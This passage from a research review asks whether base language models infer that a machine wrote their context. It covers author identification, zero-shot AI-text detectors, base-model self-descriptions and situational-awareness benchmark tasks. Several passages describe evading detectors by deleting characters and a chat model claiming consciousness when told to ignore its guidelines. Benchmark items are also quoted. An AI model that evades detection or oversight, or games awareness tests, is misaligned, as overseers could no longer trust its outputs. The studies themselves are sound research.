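Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied drift in more ordinary use. They had a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. When the prompt already included five answers sampled separately from the model, most of the early shift disappeared. Kim and colleagues note that levelling off is necessary for a martingale but not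 sufficient. If belief about authorship behaved the same way, a story's first few passages might shift the average belief, but later ones would not keep moving it towards certainty.

Larger models may also drift less. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pretrained models adjust their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule, which should reduce drift. But janus had the impression that text from the GPT-4 base model began to describe itself sooner than text from earlier models. The larger model may have started from a higher probability of machine authorship, or its branches may have given janus better material to choose from. Consistency may also vary with the kind of evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that language models responded to true evidence much as Bayesian theory requires,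 but not to other types of evidence.

None of these experiments made authorship the hidden cause. They give good reason to expect some drift in real models, but no reason to expect it to favour a machine author.

### A test without selection

An experimenter could separate inference from selection by starting with several thousand openings from unpublished stories and essays that are known to be human-written and do not mention AI or simulated worlds. Unpublished work is safer because the model cannot have memorised it, and because recent web pages may be machine-written. The base model would write one 1,000-token continuation of each opening at temperature 1, with no discarded tokens and no second attempts. The human author's next 1,000 tokens would be the control.

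Readers who did not know which continuation was which would then mark any passage where a character or narrator says that the world is simulated, that a machine wrote the text, that a language model wrote it, or that this particular model did. They would score each claim separately.

A higher rate in the model's continuations would show that selection was not the whole explanation, but it would not show inference, since the model might overproduce such lines whatever it had read. To test for inference, the experimenter would give the model its own continuation and the human author's as separate contexts, have it write another 1,000 tokens after each, and score only the new text. If the lines were more common after the model's own writing, the difference would come from what the model had read. Contexts that already contained such a line would need a separate analysis, because one such line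 makes others more likely. In a third condition, people could use Loom on the same openings to measure how much selection adds.

Measuring how often striking lines occur requires many runs. If 1% of runs contained one, a set of 300 runs would have about a 5% chance of containing none. With 5,000 runs of each kind, rates of 0.1% and 0.5% could be told apart, since they would produce about 5 and 25 cases.

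As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test like this. Sampling the text would be easy with a base model whose weights are public. Scoring it would be harder, since 5,000 pairs of continuations contain 10 million tokens. A chat model would probably have to score them first, with people checking everything it flagged and a random sample of the rest.

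## Can a base model tell who wrote a text, and does this improve with scale?

A more direct way to test what a base model has inferred about an author is to end the text where a name should come and read the next-token probabilities, which doesn't require a character to say anything or a person to choose among branches. Janus ran such a test on the GPT-4 base model with two human authors. It measures what users of base models call "truesight", a model's ability to work out a surprising amount about whoever or whatever produced its prompt.

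### Two comments from LessWrong

Janus copied two comments from the same LessWrong discussion, by gwern and by Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI evaluation organisation METR. Janus added a dash and the words "comment by" after each comment, then looked at the model's probabilities for the next token. After gwern's comment, about 92% of the probability went to tokens that begin gwern's name. After Barnes's comment, "Beth" got about 6% and was not the most likely token.

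Six per cent is still high for one name among all the people who might have written a comment. As a baseline, janus measured the probability of "Beth" after gwern's comment and found it about 1,098 times lower. Replacing gwern's comment with Barnes's therefore raised the log-probability of her name by about 7.0 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,098.

Janus gave the same prompts to davinci-002, a weaker OpenAI base model that janus says has the same training cutoff. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

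| What changed | GPT-4 base model | davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in "Beth" from gwern's comment to Barnes's | 1,098-fold (7.0 nats) | 4.0-fold (1.4 nats) |
| Rise in "gw" from Barnes's comment to gwern's | 35-fold (3.6 nats) | 4.2-fold (1.4 nats) |
| Evidence for the right pairing over the swapped one | about 39,000 to 1 (10.6 nats) | about 17 to 1 (2.8 nats) |

The combined figure is the most useful because it cancels out a model's general tendency to name gwern. If the model follows Bayes' rule, dividing the odds of "Beth" against "gw" after Barnes's comment by the same odds after gwern's removes the prior odds. The result is how many times more likely Barnes's comment is under the model if she wrote it than if gwern did, multiplied by how many times more likely gwern's comment is if he wrote it than if she did.

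The 1,098-fold figure is the product of two factors. After gwern's comment, all other names share the remaining 8% of the probability, which by itself makes each about 12 times less likely. The other factor, about 90, is specific to Barnes.

Janus also reported that the probability of the correct name grew about 66-fold for gwern and 576-fold for Barnes from davinci-002 to the GPT-4 base model. The gwern figure overstates the improvement. Janus's numbers imply that the GPT-4 base model was also about eight times as likely as davinci-002 to name gwern after Barnes's comment, where that was wrong. Only the remaining factor of about eight came from telling the comments apart. For Barnes, the corresponding factors are about 2 and 275, so nearly all of the gain came from that.

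### How far the result goes

Two comments are a very small sample, and one of them is an easy case because its author, gwern, had written more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong, as another user pointed out. Cancelling the prior odds doesn't remove this advantage, because a model trained on thousands of someone's comments has also had more chance to learn how that person writes.

Subject matter also helped. The prompt never mentioned LessWrong, yet the GPT-4 base model gave substantial probability only to people who comment there. Janus acknowledged that few people have detailed things to say in public about language models and alignment, so the topic narrows the list of likely authors even without evidence from style.

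The comparison between models doesn't isolate size either. OpenAI has not published the size, design or training data of GPT-4, and any of these could explain its lead over davinci-002. When another user repeated the test with two post-trained models, the public chat version of GPT-4 named gwern in 10 out of 10 tries and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 9. So recognising gwern didn't require GPT-4, and models could still do it after post-training.

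Gwern later replicated the result on the GPT-4 base model by pasting in one of his new comments, followed by a date and "Author:". The model readily named him. Since the comments were new, it could not have memorised them together with his name, but the test still used the same author, who is easy to identify.

A blogger who writes as Dynomight tested a somewhat harder case. Before publishing a post, Dynomight asked ten chat models who had written it. Kimi K2 and Claude 4.5 Opus were right, while the other eight named better-known writers, five of them choosing Scott Alexander. Llama 3.1 405B base, given the post followed by "Author:", answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The blog once had a subscription form with the name spelled that way, so the model may have been predicting the usual end of a page from that blog, though it had to recognise the blog to do so. Each model had only one or a few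 tries, and the base model got a different prompt from the chat models. The result suggests that a base model can name a less famous author, but it is weak evidence that base models are generally better at this than chat models.

### Larger studies of author identification

The largest recent study used chat models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

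Fable 5.2 was much better at identifying familiar writers. It identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the relevant forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by users with none. It correctly named 76% of the reviewers it rated most familiar and none of those it rated completely unfamiliar. This supports the objection about gwern's 11,000 comments.

Desai and colleagues also measured how well a model can guess a text's author from its topic. For 34 recent papers on language processing, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked who wrote it. Knowing who works on a subject explains part of the ability, but the full text adds a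 good deal more.

These models can reason at length before they answer, so their scores don't show what a base model infers in a single next-token prediction. In studies closer to base models, researchers have mostly inferred authorship from a pretrained model's probabilities. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a 2024 method that used Llama 3 70B's probabilities to score how well a disputed text fits each candidate's known writing. The method picked the right author from ten candidates about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) also used a model's probabilities, without training it on authorship, and found that results improved consistently with model size. In *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), which tested short passages by 27 literary authors,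 accuracy also rose with size, but the gain per added parameter shrank.

That is better evidence for an effect of scale than a comparison of two OpenAI models, but the trend isn't uniform. *Language Models Model Us* tested whether GPT-3.5 could infer facts about people from about 300 words of their dating profiles. The model was right about gender 86% of the time and education 79% of the time, but its probabilities for age were no better than the population average. The post also briefly compared an early GPT-3.5 with a later GPT-4 model and found no clear difference in accuracy, though it cites earlier work in which larger models consistently did better.

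Nobody appears to have run janus's test systematically, with many authors and a family of base models that differ only in size. *Truesight*, a benchmark proposal, includes a control such a study would need. It would use separate test sets for authors whose writing is public and for recruits whose writing has never been in any training data.

### From human authors to machine authors

Janus thought that truesight would extend to the model's own text, so that a model could become aware of its situation while generating. The results on human authors support only part of this. A base model can learn gwern's style because its training data contain thousands of comments with his name attached. The data also contain text that people have labelled as written by ChatGPT or another system, so the model can perhaps learn what a particular company's models sound like. But the data contain none of the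 model's own writing.

Desai and colleagues found the same pattern when chat models tried to identify other models. Fable 5.2 named the right company for nearly all texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only 1 of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. When a model is too new to appear much in the training data, its style can still reveal which company made it, but the exact model is almost impossible to identify. A base model reading its own output faces a similar problem, and that output also lacks the consistent house style that post-training produces.

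A base model can also generate text that attributes human writing to a machine. Gwern reports that in a dialogue about one of his unpublished essays, a character written by the GPT-4 base model accused him of smelling like GPT-2. He wondered whether GPT models smell like him instead. A test that counted only correct attributions would miss this kind of error.

### Detecting machine text from a base model's probabilities

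Separate research on zero-shot detectors shows how much evidence of machine authorship a base model's probabilities contain. These detectors compute a score from the probabilities without training a classifier on human and AI text. *DetectGPT* (2023), an early example, compared a passage's probability with those of slightly altered versions. It detected GPT-3 text about as well as classifiers trained for the purpose.

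Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, measure how much each token depends on the text before it. Their detector uses the base model Falcon-7B to compute each token's log-probability twice, once given all the earlier text and once given only the previous token. The difference is the gain from context.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recipe continues "the flour and butter". With the whole recipe in view, the model gives "butter" a probability of 20%. With only "and" in view, it gives 0.1%. The gain is the natural logarithm of 200, or 5.3 nats. The detector then works out the gain the model expected at that point, by averaging over every token that might have come next, weighted by its full-context probability. In symbols, where p is the full-context distribution and q the short-context one, the score for a token x is

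log [p(x) / q(x)] − Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. If the expected gain was 4.5 nats, "butter" scores +0.8. The detector adds up the scores for the whole passage and divides by the standard deviation that the model's own probabilities imply. High totals point to an AI author.

Across three benchmarks, the average AUROC was 94.8%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing gives 50%. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of human texts, the detector caught 79.6% of AI texts. When Tang and colleagues extended their samples from 64 to 256 tokens, the share caught rose from about 40% to 80%, as one would expect if each token adds a little evidence. However, AI texts are fairly easy to disguise. On one benchmark, deleting characters from them cut the share caught from 66% to 21%.

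Judging a text by its probability alone works much worse. On a benchmark called GEN, this method had an AUROC of 43%, slightly worse than guessing. Falcon-7B assigned lower probability to text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B than to human writing in nearly every comparison. So the probabilities contain evidence of who wrote a text, but extracting it requires a suitable calculation.

The formula also implies that a base model's own output scores exactly zero on average if each token is sampled from the model's full-context probabilities, because the method subtracts the model's expected value. With Falcon-7B as the scorer, human drafts on GEN averaged 0.06 and AI drafts 4.57. A passage sampled from Falcon-7B at temperature 1 should therefore score near zero, like the human drafts. The detector works on text from other models because that text departs from Falcon-7B's predictions.

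### Whether the model uses the evidence

A detector's success shows that someone outside the model can extract evidence of authorship, but not that the model's predictions depend on that evidence. For example, Tang and colleagues' score requires running the model a second time with most of the text hidden, which doesn't happen when a model writes a story.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models and the chat models made from them. The test texts were German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity as they read a text. Laubrock also compared the probabilities the models gave to the answers "human" and "AI" when asked who wrote it.

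The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the answers did not. The answers often favoured "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI ones. A general bias towards answering "human" could not cause this, since it would affect both kinds of text equally. Post-training made the answers less sensitive on average. When Laubrock told the models what share of the texts were AI-written, the base models adjusted in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires.

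This is more a warning about direct questions than evidence that base models can't recognise machine text. Several base models also failed to say correctly whether negated statements were true, although probes could read the truth from their internal activity almost perfectly. The quiz format may be the obstacle, whereas "comment by" is a natural end to a forum comment. The texts also differed in length. Laubrock cut the chat messages to 25 words, while the comment janus used for gwern was about 300 words, according to *Language Models Model Us*.

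The probes don't show that the model infers authorship either. Simple classifiers that counted word sequences also separated the texts, so a model might track such surface patterns without connecting them to authorship. To show that it infers machine authorship, an experimenter would have to change the activity that the probes detect and see whether the model's continuations shift towards machine writing.

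### Two opposed effects of scale

A larger base model predicts human text better, so its own text should usually contain fewer signs that a machine wrote it. So even if larger models are better at telling who wrote a text, they may not be quicker to recognize their own output as machine-written.

Current detectors have trouble identifying base-model text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how base models and the corresponding chat models continued the same human-written openings. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the chat models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. For GPTZero, the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. However, the researchers had filtered out degenerate base-model text, which would have been easier to spot, and commercial detectors may be trained mainly on chat-model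 output. The base models' text also differed measurably from human text. In all five genres, it shared fewer word sequences with a large collection of older web text than the human continuations did, though more than the chat models' text did. The study compared stages of training, so its figures don't show how base-model text changes with model size.

Better prediction of human text doesn't guarantee convincing samples. Suppose a model gives 0.5% of its probability at each step to tokens no person would write there. In training, this raises its loss by only about 0.005 nats per token. But a 300-token sample has about a 78% chance of containing at least one such token, which would be enough for a good reader to tell that a model wrote the text.

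The table illustrates both effects with invented numbers. The small model's text contains 0.05 nats per token of evidence that a machine wrote it, and the large model's contains 0.01. When reading, the small model detects 10% of the available evidence and the large model detects 60%. Each cell gives the number of tokens needed to raise the odds of a machine author from 1:999 to 1:1.

| | Text by the small model | Text by the large model |
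|---|---|---|
| Small model reading | 1,380 | 6,900 |
| Large model reading | 230 | 1,150 |

The large model needs only a sixth as many tokens as the small model to detect the small model's text. But when each model reads its own text, the large model needs 1,150 tokens and the small model 1,380, because the large model reads better but its text is also harder to detect. With slightly different numbers, the large model would need more tokens than the small one. Studies that test increasingly large models on the same chat-model text measure only the improvement in reading. So does janus's test, since gwern's comments did not become more like other people's as the model grew. Whether a model recognizes its own output better as it grows is a narrower question, which researchers have studied mainly in chat models.

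In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found that OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, detected ChatGPT's text with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.81, while GPT-J-6B, almost fifty times larger, reached only 0.45. The larger model's poor result may have more to do with the formula they used than with what the model could infer, because Tang and colleagues obtained far better results with a different formula from Falcon-7B, which is about the size of GPT-J-6B, though they tested it on other texts.

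Under the martingale argument, drift towards inferring a machine author also requires the model to detect flaws that it failed to avoid, a condition the table leaves out. The drift therefore depends on whether reading improves faster than writing as models grow. Measuring that would take a family of base models trained on the same data at several sizes, with each model reading text from itself and every other model.

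## What does a base model say when asked to describe itself?

A request such as "Describe yourself and your situation" is about whoever answers it, whereas naming the author of a comment requires a base model to infer something about another writer. A base model has no default speaker, so its self-description depends on what kind of document the prompt seems to come from and who would be answering in it.

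### Twenty answers from the GPT-4 base model

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, and his colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of language models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Most of it is multiple choice, but in one task the model writes a long description of itself and its situation. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans says the most surprising result came from giving this task to the GPT-4 base model.

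He had expected the GPT-4 base model to answer as a human. He says GPT-3.5 sometimes claims to be someone like Bob, a programmer in Chicago. The GPT-4 base model also sometimes claimed to be human, but 15 of its 20 answers, sampled at temperature 1, discussed AI, although the prompts had not mentioned it.

With only 20 answers, the 95% confidence interval for that 75% runs from about 53% to 89%. This covers only sampling error, and different prompts might have changed the result more. "Discusses AI" is also a broader category than "says it is an AI", so an answer written as an engineer describing a machine learning job would count towards the 15. Some answers included "I'm a neural network" or "I'm an AI", others seemed to come from a human but discussed AI at length, and some turned into code that looked like part of a language model. Evans doesn't say how many answers fell into each group.

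Evans calls the answers very incoherent, but he is confident that they mentioned AI much more often than chance. He gives no figure for chance. One could estimate it by asking the same model for equally detailed answers from someone who is clearly a person, and counting how often those answers mention AI.

The prompts were less neutral than "Describe yourself" suggests. The longer one asked how the current situation had come about and whether different stages had led to it. The shorter one asked for concrete detail in a specific format. Evans accepts that such questions contain implicit clues that they might be for an AI, though he considers the clues subtle. A student could be asked similar questions about how a course is going, and some answers treated them as questions about a course.

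Evans thinks the more likely explanation is that the questions resemble those people put to machines, so the GPT-4 base model predicts a machine's reply, just as it would predict a nurse's reply to questions usually put to nurses. The model may instead know, in some general sense, that it is an AI, but Evans favors the first explanation because it needs only ordinary next-token prediction and no deeper or more systematic self-awareness.

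Evans still finds this impressive. He guesses that the training data ended in 2021, when the web contained few conversations between people and AI systems apart from science fiction and discussions of the Turing test. If so, the model connected a prompt of roughly 100 words with a very small part of its training data. janus saw a similar skill when the same model recognised gwern from a single comment. But Evans acknowledges that OpenAI may have included more text about AI than he assumes.

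Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4 and often talked about being Bing. The interviewer suggested that this was earlier evidence that the base model was self-aware. Evans replied that Bing had been post-trained and almost certainly had a prompt describing its situation.

Neither of Evans's explanations involves an inference about who wrote the context. People wrote the prompts, so the GPT-4 base model's context contains only human writing when its answer begins. The model can correctly treat that text as human and still predict that a machine will speak next. The result therefore shows that the model fairly often predicted a machine speaker, not that it detected a machine author in the text it was given. Neither of the direct statements Evans quotes names GPT-4.

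The explanations predict different answers to other prompts. If the model answers as an AI because it has inferred that it is one, it should do so even when a question seems meant for a person. If its answers depend on resemblance, who it claims to be should change with the way the question is presented. The claims to be human slightly favour resemblance, because they show that the model's answers varied even on these prompts.

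### First-person statements in Pythia and OLMo 2

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, varied the presentation systematically, using much smaller models. She studied published checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, from two model families. Pythia's training data, the Pile, predates the spread of AI assistants, while OLMo 2's newer data included some assistant transcripts. Šekrst tested 34 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, two of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion, and 32 of an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion.

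She also tested OLMo 2 after each of three stages of post-training. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example dialogues. The second, preference optimisation, trains it towards the better answer in each of many pairs. The third, reinforcement learning, produces the finished chat model.

Her test has 40 items. Twelve measure the probabilities of particular next words, ten compare the probabilities of whole sentences, and eight are open questions for the post-trained models only. The other ten produced nearly all the generated text. Each takes a statement such as "I am conscious" or "I am afraid of being shut down" and presents it in five frames:

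- a direct question, laid out as a question and answer
- a story in which someone puts the question to a chatbot
- a quotation of the statement, which the model must attribute to a source
- a third-person report of what "the model" said when asked
- the same question after a contrary premise: "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever."

Šekrst sampled 25 continuations of up to 60 tokens for each combination at temperature 0.8, for a total of 1,250 per checkpoint and about 90,000 in the whole study. She then searched the continuations for first-person claims to be an AI, such as "I'm a language model", and for third-person mentions of AI systems.

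The smaller Pythia model made such a first-person claim in 62 of 42,500 continuations, or 0.15%. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. When prompted with "Are you conscious?", the model typically wrote as a human, such as someone discussing meditation or an interviewee answering a reporter.

The OLMo 2 base model made no such claims when tested before training and again after one billion tokens of text. The claims had appeared by 147 billion tokens, and from then until 4 trillion tokens they occurred 6 to 45 times per 1,250 continuations, without becoming more frequent. Of the 765 claims across all checkpoints, 74% came in the story frame. They appeared in about 7% of story continuations, compared with 0.8% for the direct question. Third-person mentions of AI were far more common, appearing in 29% of all continuations.

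Šekrst concludes that the base model had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, but not to be one. The distribution of claims across frames supports her conclusion. In a story where someone questions a chatbot, a human author would have the chatbot answer as a machine, so the story is enough to explain most of the 765 claims.

Her sentence comparisons are harder to interpret. Across ten sets of sentences, the OLMo 2 base model gave statements like "I feel anxious today" an average log-probability per token 1.11 higher than ones like "I run on GPUs today". This could mean that "I" usually refers to a human, but the machine statements are also odd English. The gap was still 0.80 after supervised fine-tuning, when the model often called itself an AI, so it is a poor measure of what kind of speaker a model predicts.

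### Phrases in the training text

Šekrst counted phrases in two pretraining datasets and two post-training datasets to find out where the first-person claims came from. For OLMo 2's pretraining, she used Dolma v1.7, a published dataset that approximates the actual data. The datasets range from about half a billion to 2.6 trillion tokens, so the table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Fine-tuning dialogues | Preference pairs |
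|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I am a language model" | 0 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Even at a low rate, a phrase can appear many times in a large corpus. "As an AI language model" occurs 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the fine-tuning dialogues. These totals are of the same order of magnitude, but the phrase is about 9,500 times denser in the dialogues because they contain so much less text. The counts for preference pairs include both preferred and rejected answers, so they don't show that training rewarded the phrase.

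Šekrst had expected the OLMo 2 base model to learn the standard AI denial of having feelings from Dolma. She tested this by comparing the probabilities of six possible next words after "As an AI language model, I don't have". At the end of the main pretraining run, "access" had 96% of the probability and "feelings" only 0.13%. People write that they don't have access to something much more often than that they don't have feelings, and mentioning an AI did little to change the model's prediction. After supervised fine-tuning, "feelings" rose to 25%.

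She argues that inability can't explain the base model's result, because the probability of "feelings" stayed low throughout training while the model's other abilities grew. But this evidence applies only to a model of that size and type. A model with a billion parameters may never learn to use a phrase so rare in its training data.

A much larger base model did produce the denial. *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment with the base model of DeepSeek v3.1, which has hundreds of billions of parameters. The prompt only introduced a conversation between a human and GPT-5, Claude-5 or Grok-5, names chosen to stand for near-future assistants. The author generated 50 completions for each name at temperature 1. In one, the human asks GPT-5 how it feels, and GPT-5 replies, "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings".

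In another completion from the same prompt, GPT-5 says it is conscious. The base model had set that conversation in Boston in 2017. Before the denial, it had described GPT-5 as a language model and said the conversation would focus on AI alignment and ethics. In both cases, GPT-5's answer fits the description that came before it. The author chose the examples by hand and found many completions incoherent, so the examples don't show how often either answer occurs. DeepSeek's model is also newer than OLMo 2 and was trained on different data, so size may not explain the difference. But the denial can appear without post-training when the text names an AI.

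### The effect of the frame and the chat template

Šekrst also measured how often the continuations contained a denial. Her program searched for expressions such as "no" and "I don't", which are common in any text, so the base model's denial rates mean little by themselves. She relies instead on the differences in these rates between frames.

| Frame | OLMo 2 base model | Finished chat model |
|---|---|---|
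| Direct question | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Story about a chatbot | 53.6% | 35.6% |
| Quotation | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| Third-person report | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| Contrary premise | 53.6% | 92.0% |

In the base model, the highest and lowest rates are 43 percentage points apart. Much of that difference comes from the quotation frame, where the question is about a sentence's origin and gives the model little reason to deny anything. The direct question and the contrary premise make the fairest comparison because the question and the addressee are the same in both. Their rates differ by 12 points in the base model and 33 in the finished chat model, so post-training made the answers depend more on what the prompt assumed.

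The format of the prompt had an even larger effect. Chat models normally receive a conversation in a template, with special markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Base models don't follow these templates, so Šekrst gave them plain text. Comparing a base model with a templated chat model therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of format. To separate the two, she also gave plain text to the three post-trained stages.

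These models claimed to be an AI in 31% to 34% of continuations with the template and 5% to 7% without it, compared with 1.8% for the base model. After the contrary premise, removing the template reduced denials from 92–96% to 49–53%, about the same as in the base model. Training also changed the model's behavior without the template, since the rise in "feelings" from 0.13% to 25% was measured entirely in plain text. But most of the tendency to speak as an AI appeared only when the format indicated an assistant. Šekrst cautions that plain text is unfamiliar to a chat model, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of the template's contribution.

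A prompt's format can also lead a base model to answer as an AI assistant before any post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method in which developers placed fourteen example conversations before a user's question and had a base model continue in the assistant's role. The model answers as an AI because the document it is continuing includes one. Evans's questions may have had a weaker version of the same effect if they resemble questions people ask machines.

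### Who is "I"?

These results lead Šekrst to ask when a model's statement about itself is evidence of what it describes. One requirement, which she calls the reference condition, is that the "I" in the statement refers to the system that produced it. She takes the idea from the philosopher John Perry, who imagines a shopper whose torn sack of sugar is leaving a trail across a supermarket. The shopper may know that whoever has the torn sack is making a mess, but to say "I am making a mess", he must also realise that the torn sack is his.

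A statement can be true of a system and still fail this condition. When DeepSeek's base model described GPT-5 in the first person as an AI language model, the description also fitted the base model, but "I" meant GPT-5. Evans's example, "I'm a neural network", is similarly ambiguous because it is true of both the GPT-4 base model and any AI character it might be writing. A better test would ask about something that differs between the two. For example, an AI character would probably say that its makers had trained it to help people, which is false of a base model.

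Šekrst argues that base models fail the reference condition because "I" refers to whichever speaker the text makes likely. In her data, that speaker was usually a human or a chatbot in a story.

There is good reason not to treat a speaker's claims in a base model's text as the model's own. "I" refers to whoever says it, even someone with amnesia who doesn't know who he is, but only if the words are the speaker's own. An actress playing Hamlet can say that she is Danish without making a claim about herself, as Šekrst points out, because there is also a person offstage who would answer differently. Nothing in a base model's text marks any speaker as the one offstage. This is partly an argument about what language models are and doesn't follow from the counts alone.

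Her other requirement is that the reported state must help cause the report. An old recording of someone saying that it is raining fails this requirement, because today's weather did not cause the recording. The requirement seldom needs to be checked for base models, because their statements are usually about somebody else.

She doesn't claim that post-trained models fail the reference condition, since an assistant's "I" might refer to the deployed system. But these models' descriptions of themselves conflict. The finished OLMo 2 chat model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts. Much larger chat models make similar mistakes. Marks and colleagues mention that a Claude model running a vending-machine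 business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. In *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a survey of 190 models, OLMo's chat models nearly always called themselves ChatGPT when they gave a wrong name.

We use the reference condition to decide when to trust a statement, so a base model can fail it and still infer that a machine wrote its context, as in the example of the grandmother's recipe blog. Šekrst's study could hardly have detected such an inference, because her prompts were short and written by people, and the continuations stopped after 60 tokens. At the illustrative rate of 0.02 nats per token used earlier, 60 tokens would supply 1.2 nats of evidence, which would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 300.

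### Comparing the two results

The GPT-4 base model discussed AI in 75% of its answers, while the OLMo 2 base model claimed to be an AI in 0.8% of its answers to direct questions. These figures are not directly comparable, because Evans counted any discussion of AI and Šekrst used quite different prompts. Her direct questions, such as whether "you" have feelings or are in pain, are mostly ones that people ask each other. If resemblance explains both results, we would expect human answers to those questions and frequent talk of AI after questions about the stages that led to the present situation.

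The models also differ greatly in size. Šekrst's have between 0.4 and 1.4 billion parameters, and she notes that results at this scale may not carry over to much larger systems. GPT-4's exact size is undisclosed, but it is certainly far larger. A large model may be able to connect a subtly worded question with the few documents in which people question machines, even if a small one can't.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of model sizes but offers only limited evidence. It reports questionnaire results from 206 models with public weights, 82 of them base models. One scale measures how readily a model says that it feels distress, loses control or has other troubling traits. Among base models, scores on this scale barely correlated with size (+0.11). Among post-trained models, larger ones tended to make such claims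 less often (−0.42).

This suggests that size alone doesn't change how readily base models describe the speaker as distressed. But the base models could answer only with numbers on the scale, so they couldn't say whether they were an AI or a person. Plisiecki and colleagues imposed this restriction because plain prompts had produced usable answers only about half the time in a trial with one base model. The scale was also less reliable for base models than for post-trained ones, so the study could have missed a modest relationship with size.

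The models also answered as a typical person. Base models agreed with the distress items slightly more in that role than when answering as themselves, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A human who thinks other people are more troubled than he is would give the same pattern of answers, so the difference is not clear evidence of self-knowledge.

Training data are the other large difference. The OLMo 2 base model claimed to be an AI in 1.9% of its continuations and the smaller Pythia model in 0.15%. The assistant transcripts in OLMo 2's data could explain this gap, but OLMo 2 also has more than twice as many parameters. If Evans is right that the GPT-4 base model's data ended in 2021, those data, like Pythia's, contained few real conversations with AI assistants. The model's frequent talk of AI would be due mainly to its greater ability or to the wording of his prompts. If OpenAI included later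 or specially chosen text, that text could explain much of it. Giving Evans's prompts to base models of several sizes trained on the same data would help to separate these possibilities.

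## How do base and chat models compare on tests of situational awareness?

Most of the Situational Awareness Dataset is multiple choice, so a program can score the answers and researchers can compare models on far more than 20 self-descriptions. In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans says the benchmark has about 17 tasks and 12,000 questions, and that he and his colleagues ran it on 19 models. A later survey, *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), reports more than 13,000 questions in seven categories.

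### The tasks and the scores

Some questions ask for facts about the model, such as "When were you released?" or "What architecture do you use?" Others ask what a language model can directly influence, or whether a prompt comes from pretraining, fine-tuning or a test of the model's abilities. In one task, the model must distinguish its own text from human text. In another, called identity leverage, the prompt gives humans and AIs different instructions, and the model must follow the one that applies to it, for example by answering in German instead of English.

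Two further tasks require a model to go against its training. In one, it must write "0 1" fifty times and then continue with something that would almost never follow in ordinary text. In the other, it must choose two words at random and give one a 70% chance of being its next word and the other 30%. A model could not pass this second task by imitating a record of correct answers, because each answer would contain one word and the words would vary, so the model would spread its probability over many words. A base model that fails either task has done what its training rewarded, so the failure reveals little about what it knows.

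The tasks also differ in what a right answer would show. Nearly every current language model uses the transformer architecture, so a model can answer that question correctly by predicting a language model as the speaker, without knowing which one. Identity leverage needs even less, since any AI should follow the same instruction. The release date does concern this particular model. But only the task with human text is about who wrote something, and because the alternative is a human author, a model could pass it by recognising machine writing in general. (Earlier work that G. summarises found that some chat models could identify their own text and base models could not.)

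Evans reports that base models generally do much worse than models with post-training, but that the GPT-4 base model beat chance on quite a few tasks. This surprised him, though less than the model's long self-descriptions did. He gives no figures for either comparison. Beating chance may not mean much on a benchmark this large, because a small margin is enough. If a task has 700 questions with four options each, guessing would average 25% and be unlikely to reach even 29%.

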